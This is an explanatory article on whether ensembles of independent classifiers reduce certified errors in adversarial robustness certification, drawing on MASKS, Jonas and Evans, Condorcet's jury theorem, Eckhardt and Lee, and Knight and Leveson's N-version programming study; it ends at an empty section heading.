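# Does adding more independent classifiers reduce certified errors, and what limits the gain?

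## What is a certified error, and what makes classifiers independent?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "cat" or "truck" for a photograph, or a numeral from 0 to 9 for a scanned digit. Most image classifiers are neural networks, and researchers have known for more than a decade that a change too small for a person to notice can make such a network switch its answer. One response is to use a certifier, a second program that tries to prove that no change to a given input within a stated limit will alter the classifier's answer. A certified answer can still be wrong, because the proof shows only that the answer is stable. An ensemble combines the outputs of several classifiers, called its members, into one answer, in the hope that disagreement among members will expose some of these stable mistakes.

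Adding classifiers that must all agree reduces certified errors, up to a point. Each additional classifier can remove wrong answers, along with some right ones, but no number of them can remove a mistake they all make. Adding more stops helping sooner when the classifiers tend to fail on the same inputs, and networks trained on the same data fail together far more often than they would by chance.

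### One image, four outcomes

A classifier might be given an image of a 7 from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits in 28 by 28 grey pixels, with 10,000 images set aside for testing. The perturbation set contains the changed versions of the image on which the classifier's answer has to stay the same. Here it might contain every image made by lightening or darkening each pixel by at most 0.1, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The classifier labels the original, and the certifier searches for a proof that the label is the same for every image in the set. There are four possible outcomes.

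| | Certifier finds a proof | Certifier finds no proof |
|---|---|---|
| Label is 7 | correct certified answer | correct answer, no certificate |
| Label is not 7 | certified error | wrong answer, no certificate |

The certifier tries to prove local robustness. A classifier $F$ is locally robust at an input $x$, for a limit $\epsilon$, if $F(x') = F(x)$ for every $x'$ whose distance from $x$ is at most $\epsilon$. A certifier is sound if it never issues a certificate where this property fails, though it may also fail to certify inputs where the property holds. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, call a certifier complete if every failure to certify comes with an actual counterexample, and incomplete if it may fail without one. Complete certification of neural networks is NP-complete, and in practice the computing time grows very rapidly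 with the size of the network, so certifiers for large networks are incomplete.

A deployed system can return the label when there is a certificate and abstain, giving no answer, when there isn't. The user then sees only the left-hand column of the table and cannot tell its two cells apart.

How often the system abstains depends on both the certifier and the classifier. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) ran three certification methods on the same network, trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The least precise method certified correct answers on 0.62% of the test images, an intermediate one on 23.31%, and the most precise on 64.41%. A more precise certifier finds more of the stable answers, and there is no reason to expect all of them to be correct.

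### Stable is not the same as correct

A certificate compares a classifier's answers with each other, not with the true label. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out that if a model is confidently wrong at some input, the certificate guarantees only that it remains wrong throughout the neighbourhood. Certifying correctness would require the true label at the moment of use, which would make the classifier unnecessary.

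The extreme case is a program that answers "7" to everything. It is locally robust at every input, however large the allowed change, so a certifier can approve all of its answers without checking them, and it would never abstain. On MNIST, about a tenth of its answers would be right and the rest would be certified errors. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) contains the formal result that no non-trivial classifier, meaning one that uses more than one label, is robust everywhere. This is because the label has to switch somewhere between an image labelled 4 and an image labelled 9, and next to that switch a small change is enough to flip it. A useful classifier with a sound certifier must therefore abstain on some possible inputs.

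The certificate does rule out a label changed by tampering. Mangal and colleagues prove that if an attacker alters an image by no more than $\epsilon$ and the system still returns a certified label, the unaltered image would have received the same label. They also prove that the share of inputs with correct certified answers is a lower bound on accuracy under any attack within this limit, provided that images of different classes lie at least $2\epsilon$ apart and that the true label does not change within $\epsilon$ of any of them. This lower bound concerns the top left cell of the table, and the theorem gives no comparable upper bound for the bottom left cell.

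### A list of changes or a whole ball

Some systems check an answer only on a finite list of changed inputs. *Meet MASKS* (Hoseinpour Dehkordi, Alizadeh and Movaghar, 2020) tested an ensemble method this way, using 100 random patterns of salt-and-pepper noise (scattered pixels turned black or white) as the perturbation set for each digit. An answer that survives such a check is verified. This is weaker than a certified answer, which holds for every point of a perturbation set that may be infinite, such as the ball of all inputs within distance $\epsilon$ of the original. Surviving 100 patterns is little evidence that an answer will survive another, especially one chosen by an attacker.

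A proof over the whole ball needs a different kind of calculation, such as interval bound propagation, which pushes ranges of values through the network instead of single values. In a toy example from Mao and colleagues, $y = 2 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and both inputs vary between −1 and 1. The sum of the inputs lies between −2 and 2, so its ReLU lies between 0 and 2, and $y$ also lies between 0 and 2. This proves that $y$ is never negative for any of the infinitely many pairs of inputs, which testing a finite number of pairs could not do.

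Another method uses a Lipschitz constant, a number $L$ that limits how fast the classifier's scores can change as the input moves. If the top class leads the runner-up by a margin $M$, and distance is Euclidean, the label cannot change within $M/(L\sqrt{2})$ of the input, which is the certified radius. A large margin guarantees a useful radius only if $L$ is known and small. Brau and colleagues give an example in which an ordinary network has a margin of 10.2 on a CIFAR-10 image, but the margin falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network with a controlled Lipschitz constant has a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same image.

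All of this depends on the certifier being sound, and an implementation can be unsound even when the method is sound on paper. If a program underestimates $L$, the radius it computes is too large. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, exploited an error of this sort in an existing certifier. They trained an MNIST network with no protection against perturbations, and the certifier passed 98.42% of the test images as correct and robust at a radius of 1.58. They then found counterexamples for 8,682 of those images.

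Some certificates hold only with a stated statistical confidence, usually about 99.9%. Most of these come from randomised smoothing, which takes a classifier's most frequent answer under random noise.

### Two uses of "certified error"

For a person who relies on the answer, a certified error is a wrong answer that has a certificate. Much of the research literature uses the term differently. Mao and colleagues define certified error as one minus certified accuracy, which is the share of test inputs on which the classifier is both right and certified. Their figure therefore covers three of the four cells in the table, including correct answers for which the certifier found no proof.

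The two quantities can differ widely. One MNIST network in their benchmark, trained with interval bounds for changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, labels 98.87% of the test images correctly and has a certified accuracy of 98.26%. Its "certified error" in their sense is 1.74%, or 174 images. Of these, 61 have the right label but no certificate. The other 113 have the wrong label, and based on the published figures, anywhere from none to all of them could also have a certificate. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, another network has a "certified error" of 64.59%, although it mislabels only 45.72% of the unperturbed images.

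This usage grew out of the sensible aim of bounding the damage an attacker could do. *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) gives a certificate that no attack that changes each pixel by at most 0.1 can push the test error on MNIST above 35%. Such a bound has to count a correct but uncertified answer as a possible error. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019) reports "verified" test error in the same sense, next to the standard test error. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020) goes further and builds the true label into the definition of certification itself. The certifier must refuse to certify whenever any input in the ball, including the original, gets a label other than the true one, so a wrong answer can never carry a certificate. This definition works for scoring a labelled test set, but it does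 not describe what a certifier can do in use.

A certifier that abstains on every input has a 100% certified error in the benchmark sense but no certified errors in the other sense. An ensemble that lowers the benchmark figure may therefore only be abstaining less often, and one that catches many stable mistakes by abstaining more often may score worse.

### Three ways to combine answers

The strictest rule is unanimity. The ensemble returns a label only if every member predicts and certifies that label, and otherwise abstains. A certified error then requires every member to certify the same wrong label for the same image.

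A majority vote returns the label that most members give. It abstains less often than a unanimous vote, but it can return a wrong label even when some members disagree. Certifying the result also requires more care, because members without their own certificates may change their votes when the image changes.

The remaining option is to average the members' numerical scores for each class and pick the class with the highest average. The ensemble is then in effect one large classifier, and a certifier has to analyse it as one. Mangal, Wang and colleagues (2022) observe in *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* that this requires access to every member's internals, whereas voting can work from the members' labels and certificates alone.

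Hoseinpour Dehkordi and colleagues use a looser rule than unanimity. Each member reports every label it gave anywhere on the perturbation list, and the ensemble accepts an answer if exactly one label appears in all of the reports. In their worked example, the image shows a 0. One member gives the labels 0, 6, 8 and 9, another gives 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, and a third gives 0, 2 and 9. None of them is stable, but the ensemble accepts 0 because it is the only label that all three gave.

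Whatever the rule, all members need the same perturbation set. Suppose member A holds a certificate for changes of up to 0.3 per pixel and member B for changes of up to 0.1. A change of 0.2 cannot change A's prediction but may well change B's, and then the two no longer agree. The joint guarantee covers only the overlap of the two sets, here changes of up to 0.1. If A's certificate covered small rotations and B's covered pixel noise, the overlap might contain little beyond the original image. The same applies to finite lists of perturbations. The MASKS experiments fixed the noise patterns in advance and used them for every classifier. If each member had received its own random patterns, the members would have had almost no test images in common.

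### What independence requires

Let $E_i$ equal 1 if member $i$ is wrong on a randomly drawn input and 0 if it is right. The errors of $n$ members are independent given the true label $Y$ if, for every class $y$,

$$P(E_1 = 1, \dots, E_n = 1 \mid Y = y) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(E_i = 1 \mid Y = y),$$

and the same holds for every smaller group of members. For somebody who already knows that the image shows an 8, the news that member A got it wrong then carries no information about member B. The definition carries over to certified errors if $E_i$ equals 1 only for wrong answers with a certificate.

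Independence is conditioned on the true label because some classes are harder than others. Suppose two classes are equally common, and two classifiers each err on 1% of images in the first class and 9% in the second. Each has an overall error rate of 5%, and multiplying these rates gives a joint error rate of 0.25%. If the classifiers are independent within each class, however, the joint error rate is 0.41%. Some of the apparent shared error in pooled figures can therefore come from the mix of classes.

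Training classifiers separately does not make them independent in this sense. Two training runs can start from different random weights and use the examples in a different order, so that no chance event in one affects the other. But the two classifiers are usually trained on the same examples, and they are tested on the same images, some of which are hard for nearly any network, such as a 4 with a closed top that looks like a 9. Their failures may well be independent on any particular image, but they are correlated over the whole test set because both classifiers fail more often on the hard images.

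Mao and colleagues measured this for networks from six certified training methods. They counted every image without a correct certified answer as a failure. This includes abstentions as well as certified errors, so the counts can only indicate how far certified errors overlap. On MNIST with changes of up to 0.1, all six networks failed on 93 of the 10,000 images. If they failed independently at the same average rate, we would expect no such images. Differences between the digits cannot explain this, because even if every failure fell within a single digit, with about a thousand test images, independent failures within that digit would produce only about 0.02 joint failures. On CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 2/255, all six networks failed on 2,350 images, compared with an expected 35. However, these networks fail on about four images in ten, and some whole classes may be hard enough to account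 for a good part of the excess.

Changing the architecture made failures only a little more independent. A five-layer and a seven-layer network, both trained with interval bounds on MNIST for changes of up to 0.3, failed on 771 and 620 images. They shared 526 failures, compared with the 48 expected if failures were independent. Changing the certifier helped even less. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, two leading certification programs both failed on 3,549 images, and exactly one of them succeeded on only 15.

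## Did adding classifiers reduce wrongly verified answers when it was tried?

Adding classifiers reduced wrongly verified answers in the most direct test, which Hoseinpour Dehkordi and colleagues published in 2020 and revised in 2022. On MNIST, a single network gave 71 wrong verified answers, while 608 networks together gave 3. The count also fell on two other image collections. Their method, MASKS (Multi-Agent Systems' Knowledge-Sharing), accepts an answer only if it is the only label that each network gave to at least one image in a list of altered images. The results need careful interpretation because this check doesn't certify the answers.

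### How MASKS reaches an answer

Each network's list contains every label it gave to the original image or its noisy copies. MASKS starts with all possible classes and goes through the networks one at a time, removing any class missing from that network's list. If exactly one class remains after the last network, it is the verified answer. If several or none remain, the system abstains.

In the earlier example of an image showing a 0, the first two networks' lists have 0, 6 and 8 in common, and only 0 is also on the third list (0, 2, 9). If the third list had been 2, 6 and 9, the system would have answered 6, even though the other two networks had both listed 0. If it had been 2 and 9, no class would have been on all three lists.

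Each extra network can remove classes from the list of surviving candidates but can't add any, so an image may go from several candidates to one, or from one to none. Another network can therefore turn a verified answer, right or wrong, into an abstention, but it can't correct a wrong one.

The method can also use facts from outside the networks. Suppose one network identifies the background of a photograph as a city street, and another can't distinguish whether the foreground shows an elephant or a car. A rule that elephants don't wander on city streets rules out the elephant and leaves the car. The published listing for this extended version starts from an empty list of classes, which would make it abstain on everything. It should start from the full list, as the basic version does. The experiments used only the networks' lists, without outside facts.

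### Elimination is weaker than stability

Two networks and three versions of one image are enough to show how far the rule is from local robustness.

| Version of the image | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 3 |
| Noisy copy 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Noisy copy 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Resulting list | 1, 2 | 1, 3 |

The only label on both lists is 1, so MASKS returns 1 as verified. This establishes only that every other class is missing from at least one list. Neither network is stable, neither labeled the original image 1, and the two never gave the same label for any version of it. If the image shows a 2, the answer is wrong. The system would have abstained if it had used either network alone.

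If the true class is on every list, elimination gives either the right answer or none. So when a verified answer is wrong, at least one network didn't produce the true label on any version of the image, and all of the networks produced the same wrong label at least once.

The study presents the rule in epistemic logic, the logic of what agents know. A follow-up, *Linear Temporal Public Announcement Logic* (Hoseinpour Dehkordi, Alizadeh and Movaghar, 2020), restates the main theorem: if the lists share at least one class, a single class remains exactly when the group has "distributed knowledge" of it. Knowledge ordinarily implies truth, but the possible worlds in this model are the labels that the networks produced, so a group of networks can "know" that a picture of a 6 shows a 0. The follow-up extends the logic to video and has no new error counts. No independent group appears to have repeated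 the original experiments.

*Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) gives a general lower bound on how often the intersection of several answer sets contains the true answer. If each of $K$ sets contains it with probability at least $1-\alpha$, their intersection contains it with probability at least $1 - K\alpha$, however the sets depend on each other. The bound is uninformative when $K$ is large. A single MNIST network's list missed the true digit on at least 71 of 10,000 images, so $\alpha$ is at least 0.0071. If the other networks were similar, the bound would fall to zero at about 141 networks, and MASKS used 608.

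The true digit survived on at least 9,519 images. With at least 71 misses each, the 608 networks would have made about 43,000 misses, all of which must have fallen on at most 481 images. If the misses had been independent, the true digit would have survived on only about 130 images. Shared errors usually hurt an ensemble, but under this rule they also protect right answers from elimination.

### The three experiments

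The three collections were MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and Fruit-360. Fashion-MNIST has small grey pictures of clothing in ten categories, which the researchers merged into four (tops, trousers, shoes and bags). Fruit-360 has colour photographs of fruit and vegetables in 131 classes. It has 22,688 test images, while the other two have 10,000 each. The researchers used the same 100 salt-and-pepper patterns for every image in MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and the same 50 for every image in Fruit-360.

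The study also reports a majority vote by the same networks. With one network, the vote is just that network's ordinary answer, so it is a baseline for measuring the noise check's effect before other networks are added.

| Collection | Method | Right | Wrong | No answer | Wrong, as a share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 1 network, no noise check | 9,892 | 108 | 0 | 1.08% |
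| | 1 network, noise check | 9,821 | 89 | 90 | 0.90% |
| | 1,000 networks, MASKS | 9,588 | 17 | 395 | 0.18% |
| | 1,000 networks, majority vote | 9,936 | 64 | 0 | 0.64% |
| MNIST | 1 network, no noise check | 9,895 | 105 | 0 | 1.05% |
| | 1 network, noise check | 9,556 | 71 | 373 | 0.74% |
| | 608 networks, MASKS | 9,519 | 3 | 478 | 0.03% |
| | 608 networks, majority vote | 9,949 | 51 | 0 | 0.51% |
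| Fruit-360 | 1 network, no noise check | 21,221 | 1,467 | 0 | 6.47% |
| | 1 network, noise check | 10,730 | 233 | 11,725 | 2.13% |
| | 74 networks, MASKS | 15,850 | 0 | 6,838 | 0% |
| | 74 networks, majority vote | 22,288 | 386 | 14 | 1.70% |

The price of the improvement varied a lot. Going from one network with a noise check to the full ensemble removed 72 wrong answers on Fashion-MNIST and lost 233 right ones, or about 3.2 right answers for each error removed. On MNIST it removed 68 errors and lost only 37 right answers, about one for every two errors. On Fruit-360 it removed all 233 errors and gained 5,120 right answers. (No errors in 15,850 answers is still compatible with a small positive error rate.)

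The noise check removed far more right answers per error than the extra networks did, at least on MNIST. For a single network there, it removed 34 of 105 errors but also 339 right answers, about ten for each error. On Fashion-MNIST it removed 19 of 108 errors, so most of the network's mistakes were stable under this noise. The researchers chose the noise partly to imitate a user who picks a poor perturbation set, and adding networks still helped.

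Fashion-MNIST was the hardest case, with 17 errors left after 1,000 networks. If the networks' mistakes had been independent, no errors would have remained long before that point. The small number of classes may be part of the reason, since an error remains only if the same wrong label is on every list. Each piece of clothing has only three possible wrong labels, and "tops" alone covers five of the ten original categories. With 131 kinds of fruit and vegetables, mistakes can be spread over many more labels.

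### Why Fruit-360 gained answers

Adding networks usually increases abstentions, but on Fruit-360 it produced 5,120 more right answers because the rule allows each network to list more than one label. With one network, an answer is verified only if the original and every noisy copy get the same label, which happened on only 48% of the Fruit-360 images. On the rest, the network's list had several labels. Other networks presumably confused the same fruit with different things, so intersecting the lists left only the true label.

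Strict unanimity, which requires every network to be stable, couldn't have done this because it gives no answer for an image on which the first network is unstable. It could have given at most 10,730 right answers, so at least 5,120 of the right answers from MASKS were for images on which the first network gave more than one label.

The same looseness can create errors. On Fruit-360, two networks gave more wrong verified answers than one. The networks' accuracy alone can't explain the increase, though the study suggests it as the cause. Under strict unanimity, any error made by the pair would already have been an error of the first network. The additional errors must have come from images for which the first network listed several labels and the second network's list ruled out all but a wrong one, as with networks A and B above. Later networks ruled out those wrong labels too, and by the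 74th none remained.

### Was it better than a majority vote?

The researchers conclude that MASKS reduces errors more than voting does. On the three image collections, voting left 64, 51 and 386 errors, and MASKS left 17, 3 and 0. But voting abstained only when classes tied for first place, which happened on 14 images in total. MASKS abstained on 4.0% of images in Fashion-MNIST, 4.8% in MNIST and 30.1% in Fruit-360. Abstaining on harder images reduces errors under any rule, so part of the difference may come from MASKS abstaining more often.

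Compared with the vote, MASKS lost about 7 right answers on Fashion-MNIST for each error it avoided, 9 on MNIST and 17 on Fruit-360. That may be a good trade in medicine, where the researchers suggest sending unverified cases to a doctor, but it's a poor one where abstaining causes serious problems.

A fair comparison would count each method's errors when both use the same networks and answer the same number of images. This requires a vote that can abstain, like the baseline in *Using Reed-Muller Codes for Classification with Rejection and Recovery* (2023), which returns a label only if the share of networks voting for it exceeds a threshold. On MNIST, the threshold would be raised until the vote abstained on 478 images, as MASKS did. The vote would then match MASKS if 48 of its 51 errors were among those 478 images. That seems quite possible, because a large ensemble is often divided on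 the images it gets wrong, but the published counts are not enough to tell.

Both methods should also be tested on the same versions of each image. MASKS ran every MNIST network on the original and 100 noisy copies, while the vote appears to have used the original alone. A useful test would run MASKS on the originals alone. Each list would then contain one label, so the method would become an ordinary unanimous vote. If that vote also left about 3 errors on MNIST with a similar number of abstentions, the noisy copies would be adding very little.

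### Beyond a list of noisy copies

A salt-and-pepper pattern can leave each of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image alone, turn it black or turn it white. That allows $3^{784}$ patterns, a number with 375 digits, and MASKS tried only 100 of them. The results don't show what an attacker could find among the others. Adding more networks doesn't change this, because they are all tested on the same 100 patterns.

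One alternative to sampling is to search for joint mistakes. In *Verification-Aided Deep Ensemble Selection*, Amir, Zelazny and colleagues (2022) connected two networks so that both received the same input. They then used a verification program to look for an image that both networks misclassified within a set distance of a correctly classified one. If the search finishes, it either finds a joint mistake or proves that the pair has none within that distance of the original image. The computation required grows exponentially with the number of networks, so they worked with pairs. They used images of digits and clothing, as MASKS did, but they aimed to choose better members for an ensemble and did not test the intersection rule.

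Jonas and Evans (2020) ran the closest independent test of adding networks, in *Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles*. They combined a unanimous vote, in which the ensemble returns a label only if every member gives it, with proofs covering every change of up to 0.1 per pixel. All of their MNIST networks had the same architecture, but each network in an ensemble was trained to resist changes to different digits. In the ten-network ensemble, each member specialised in one digit. The results on unaltered images were as follows.

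| Networks | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.0% | 5.0% | none |
| 2 | 93.7% | 1.3% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 91.6% | 0.3% | 8.1% |
| 10 | 90.2% | 0.1% | 9.7% |

Per thousand images, going from one network to two removed 37 errors and lost 13 right answers, while going from five to ten removed 2 errors and lost 14 right answers. The rows differ in more than the number of networks, since the single network had to resist changes to all ten digits, which probably made it less accurate. When Jonas and Evans averaged the scores of the ten specialised networks, with no abstentions, the error was already down to 1.5%. Requiring unanimity reduced it to 0.1%.

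Their proofs also covered more images as the ensemble grew. For a single network, they proved for 72.7% of test images that no allowed change would produce a wrong label. For ten networks, they proved for 85.4% that no allowed change would make all ten agree on a wrong label. The ensemble's guarantee is weaker because an attacker may still be able to make it abstain.

These percentages don't count certified errors, because Jonas and Evans's definition of robustness requires the correct label. Their error figures still give an upper limit on certified errors when every member must certify the same label, since a certified error then requires all of them to give the same wrong label for the unaltered image. With ten networks, this happened on one image in a thousand, which was labelled 6 and which all ten classified as a 1.

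## How far do errors fall when classifiers err independently, and when they do not?

Independent errors almost disappear once an ensemble has a few members. Shared errors fall more slowly and eventually stop falling. In a very large ensemble, a majority vote still fails on every input that most classifiers of that kind get wrong, and a unanimous vote fails on every input that all of them get wrong.

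Jonas and Evans combined ten networks, and all ten gave the same wrong label on about one image in a thousand. If their errors had been independent, all ten would have been wrong together on fewer than one image in ten billion. This estimate assumes that each network was wrong on 9.8% of images, the highest rate possible given that all ten were right on 90.2%.

### If errors were independent

Suppose that each of $n$ members certifies a wrong label on a share $e$ of inputs, and that members which err on the same input always pick the same wrong label. This is the worst case, because with many classes the wrong votes often split. If errors are independent, a unanimous vote is wrong on a share $e^n$ of inputs. A majority vote with an odd number of members is wrong on a share

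$$M_n(e)=\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}e^k(1-e)^{n-k},$$

which adds up the chances of every outcome in which more than half the members err. (Whether the majority's answer still carries a valid certificate is a separate matter.)

With $e$ = 1% and three members, exactly two err with probability 3 × 0.01² × 0.99, and all three err with probability 0.01³. The probability that at least two err is therefore about 0.03%.

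| Members | Majority wrong | All wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 0.0001% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.00000001% |

The majority formula goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who studied juries and assemblies in 1785. His jury theorem assumes that voters are right independently and with the same probability. As the group grows, the majority's accuracy rises toward 100% if that probability is above one half and falls toward zero if it is below. Lars Kai Hansen and Peter Salamon applied the formula to neural networks in 1990.

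Adding independent classifiers raises accuracy slowly when each is only slightly better than chance. Kuncheva, Whitaker and colleagues, in *Is Independence Good For Combining Classifiers?*, calculated that a majority vote of nine independent classifiers is only 73.3% accurate if each is 60% accurate, but 99.9% accurate if each is 90% accurate.

When a vote must be unanimous, independence reduces certified errors, but it also reduces correct certifications because every member has to certify the right label. If each member does so on 90% of inputs, five independent members all do so on 59%, and ten on 35%. Real ensembles lose far fewer right answers, because their members tend to succeed on the same easy inputs and fail on the same hard ones.

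### A vote amplifies whatever is likelier than one half

Condorcet's condition has to hold within each class, and a low overall error rate doesn't guarantee that. Suppose 10% of inputs belong to a rare class, and each member misses 60% of them and raises a false alarm on 2% of the other inputs. Its overall error rate is 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 2% = 7.8%, far below one half.

A large vote of such members, independent within each class, has an error rate of 10%. It eliminates false alarms but misses the rare class every time, because most members misclassify each of those inputs. Small votes still reduce the error, to 6.6% with three members and 6.8% with five, but with fifteen or more the vote is worse than a single classifier.

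Zhu (2013), in *When is the majority-vote classifier beneficial?*, showed that with two equally common classes, a majority vote of many classifiers reliably helps only when the average classifier detects the positive class at least half the time and raises false alarms at most half the time. If both rates are on the same side of one half, the vote eventually puts every case into one class as more classifiers are added.

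Requiring unanimity doesn't make the ensemble reliable on the rare class either. Ten independent members would all miss a rare input 0.6% of the time and all detect one only 0.01% of the time. The ensemble would abstain on nearly every rare input, and when it did answer, it would be wrong about 98% of the time.

### Some inputs are harder than others

Classes sort inputs by difficulty only coarsely. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, let difficulty vary from one input to the next. They studied N-version programming, in which several programmers write separate programs for the same task and the computer takes a majority vote of the outputs. Their theory carries over to classifiers if each trained network is treated as one programmer's program.

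The difficulty function $\theta(x)$ is the chance that a freshly trained member gets input $x$ wrong. Its average over all inputs is the average error rate $e$. If the training runs are separate, the members' errors on any one input are independent, each with probability $\theta(x)$. A random input makes two members fail together with probability

$$E[\theta^2] = e^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta).$$

If errors were independent, the joint error rate would be $e^2$. The variance can't be negative, so on average two members fail together at least as often as they would if their errors were independent, and exactly as often only if every input is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee considered that unlikely in most applications. In the earlier example of two classes with error rates of 1% and 9%, the variance is 0.16%, which is the difference between the actual joint error rate of 0.41% and the 0.25% expected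 under independence.

By the same reasoning, the error of a larger ensemble's majority vote is the average of $M_n(\theta(x))$ over all inputs. As the ensemble grows, the share of members that get $x$ wrong approaches $\theta(x)$, so the vote ends up wrong where $\theta(x)$ is above one half and right where it is below. Its error therefore tends to the share of inputs with difficulty above one half, plus half the share with difficulty exactly one half.

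The co-failure rate is the share of inputs on which every member is wrong. For $n$ members it averages $E[\theta^n]$, which tends to the share of inputs with difficulty one as $n$ grows. Any rule that always returns one of the members' labels has an error rate at least as high as the co-failure rate. A unanimous vote is wrong at most as often as the members all fail, and less often if they sometimes all fail but give different wrong labels. The share of inputs on which all members are right tends to the share with difficulty zero.

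Two populations of classifiers with the same error rate can have very different limits. The made-up populations below each have an average error of 1%. The error correlation $r$ is the correlation between two members' error indicators, which here equals $\mathrm{Var}(\theta)/(e(1-e))$. "Many" means the limit as the ensemble grows. Members that err on the same input always give the same wrong label.

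| How often a member errs | $r$ | Majority of 3 wrong | Majority of many wrong | All of 3 wrong | All of many wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% on every input | 0 | 0.03% | 0 | 0.0001% | 0 |
| 20% on 5% of inputs, never elsewhere | 0.19 | 0.52% | 0 | 0.04% | 0 |
| Always on 0.19% of inputs, 0.81% elsewhere | 0.19 | 0.21% | 0.19% | 0.19% | 0.19% |
| 80% on 1.25% of inputs, never elsewhere | 0.80 | 1.12% | 1.25% | 0.64% | 0 |

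On moderately hard inputs, adding members still reduces the vote's errors, but more slowly. Errors on inputs that every member gets wrong remain no matter how many members are added, even though the correlation is 0.19 in both cases. On inputs where 80% of members err, adding members makes a majority vote more likely to be wrong, while requiring a unanimous vote gradually turns those errors into abstentions.

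Eckhardt and Lee had no measured difficulty functions, so they made up several. In the one they thought most realistic, no input had a difficulty above 10%, and the average program failed on about 2 inputs in 10,000. The vote needed 17 programs to get its failure rate below one in a billion, while the independence formula called for five. In another example, the vote's reliability peaked at seven programs and fell as more were added, though it stayed above that of a single program. They also proved that if no input has a difficulty above one half, a majority vote is on average at least as reliable as a single program.

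### Twenty-seven programs for the same task

The first large test of independence also came from software. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities separately write the same program, which read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each program first had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared the outputs with those of a heavily tested reference program.

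Swedish State Railways already used two separately written programs to control signals around Gothenburg. The system required a unanimous vote and abstained safely by turning the lights red when the programs disagreed.

The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and the worst succeeded on 99.03% of tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 or so expected if they failed independently. Knight and Leveson rejected independence with a test statistic of 100.5, well above the 2.33 needed for 99% confidence.

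Their published counts also make it possible to work out how much a vote would have helped.

| | Average failures per million tests | If failures were independent |
|---|---|---|
| One program | 702 | 702 |
| Two programs, both fail | 13 | 0.4 |
| Three programs, at least two fail | 37 | 1.1 |

Taking a majority of three programs would have cut failures by a factor of 19, when independence promised a factor of more than 600. That is a big shortfall, but a 19-fold improvement is still a big improvement. A vote among all 27 would not have failed once, because no test defeated more than eight of them. In terms of the difficulty function, some tests were much harder than others, but none of the million came close to a difficulty of one half. (A failure here meant any discrepancy in 241 recorded results, so programs that failed together did not necessarily give the same wrong output.)

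The shared failures had identifiable causes. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but fails in borderline cases when precision is limited. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two different orders. About half of all the faults involved two or more programs, and in the preliminary analysis every shared fault appeared at both universities. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder and lead different people to the same mistakes. They also thought testing might remove unusual faults more easily and leave the common ones.

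They did not conclude that voting was useless, because the result concerned one fairly small program, written mostly by students with less than a year of outside programming experience. But they advised against relying on voting in systems where failure could endanger lives until more evidence was available. The cost of writing every program several times also kept the method rare. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), people have started experimenting with many versions again now that language models can write programs cheaply.

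### How many votes is a correlated ensemble worth?

Two members with the same error rate $e$ and error correlation $r$ are both wrong with probability

$$e^2 + r\,e(1-e).$$

When errors are rare, even a small correlation can make the joint error rate many times larger than $e^2$. For two members that are each wrong 1% of the time, a correlation of 0.1 raises the joint error rate from 0.01% to 0.11%. If the 27 programs had all been equally reliable, their joint failures would correspond to a correlation of only about 0.02.

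With more members, correlation limits how much averaging can smooth out the votes. Let $W$ be the share of members that are wrong on a random input. If every pair has the same correlation, its variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(W) = e(1-e)\,\frac{1+(n-1)r}{n}.$$

Independent members would give $e(1-e)/n$. So $n$ correlated members have the same variance as

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

independent ones, which is called the effective number of votes. As $n$ grows, it approaches $1/r$. At a correlation of 0.1, ten members are worth 5.3 votes and a hundred are worth 9.2, and no number of them is worth more than ten. At a correlation of 0.5, the ceiling is two.

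Zhu suggests that a large correlated ensemble will behave essentially like $1/r$ independent members. But he relies on a normal approximation outside the conditions in which it is known to work, and he calls the resulting plots speculative. The effective number describes the variance correctly but can be badly misleading about rare errors, which depend on the far tail of the distribution. Three of Knight and Leveson's programs would have an effective number of 2.9, almost the same as three independent programs, yet their majority vote failed more than 30 times as often as it would have if they were independent.

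The variance does give a safe upper limit. For a majority to be wrong, $W$ must be at least one half, which is $1/2-e$ above its average. Chebyshev's inequality limits how often a quantity can stray that far from its average, given its variance. For a very large ensemble with $e$ below one half, it gives

$$P(\text{majority wrong}) \le \frac{r\,e(1-e)}{(1/2-e)^2}.$$

For two classes and equally accurate members, this is the bound that Leo Breiman proved in 2001 for random forests, which are large votes of decision trees. He wrote it as $r(1-s^2)/s^2$, where the strength $s$ is the average margin between right and wrong votes, here $1-2e$. The bound falls if the trees become more accurate or less correlated, but it is often loose. If each member has 10% error and the correlation is 0.25, the bound is 14%, which is higher than a single member's error.

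### The limit with one shared factor

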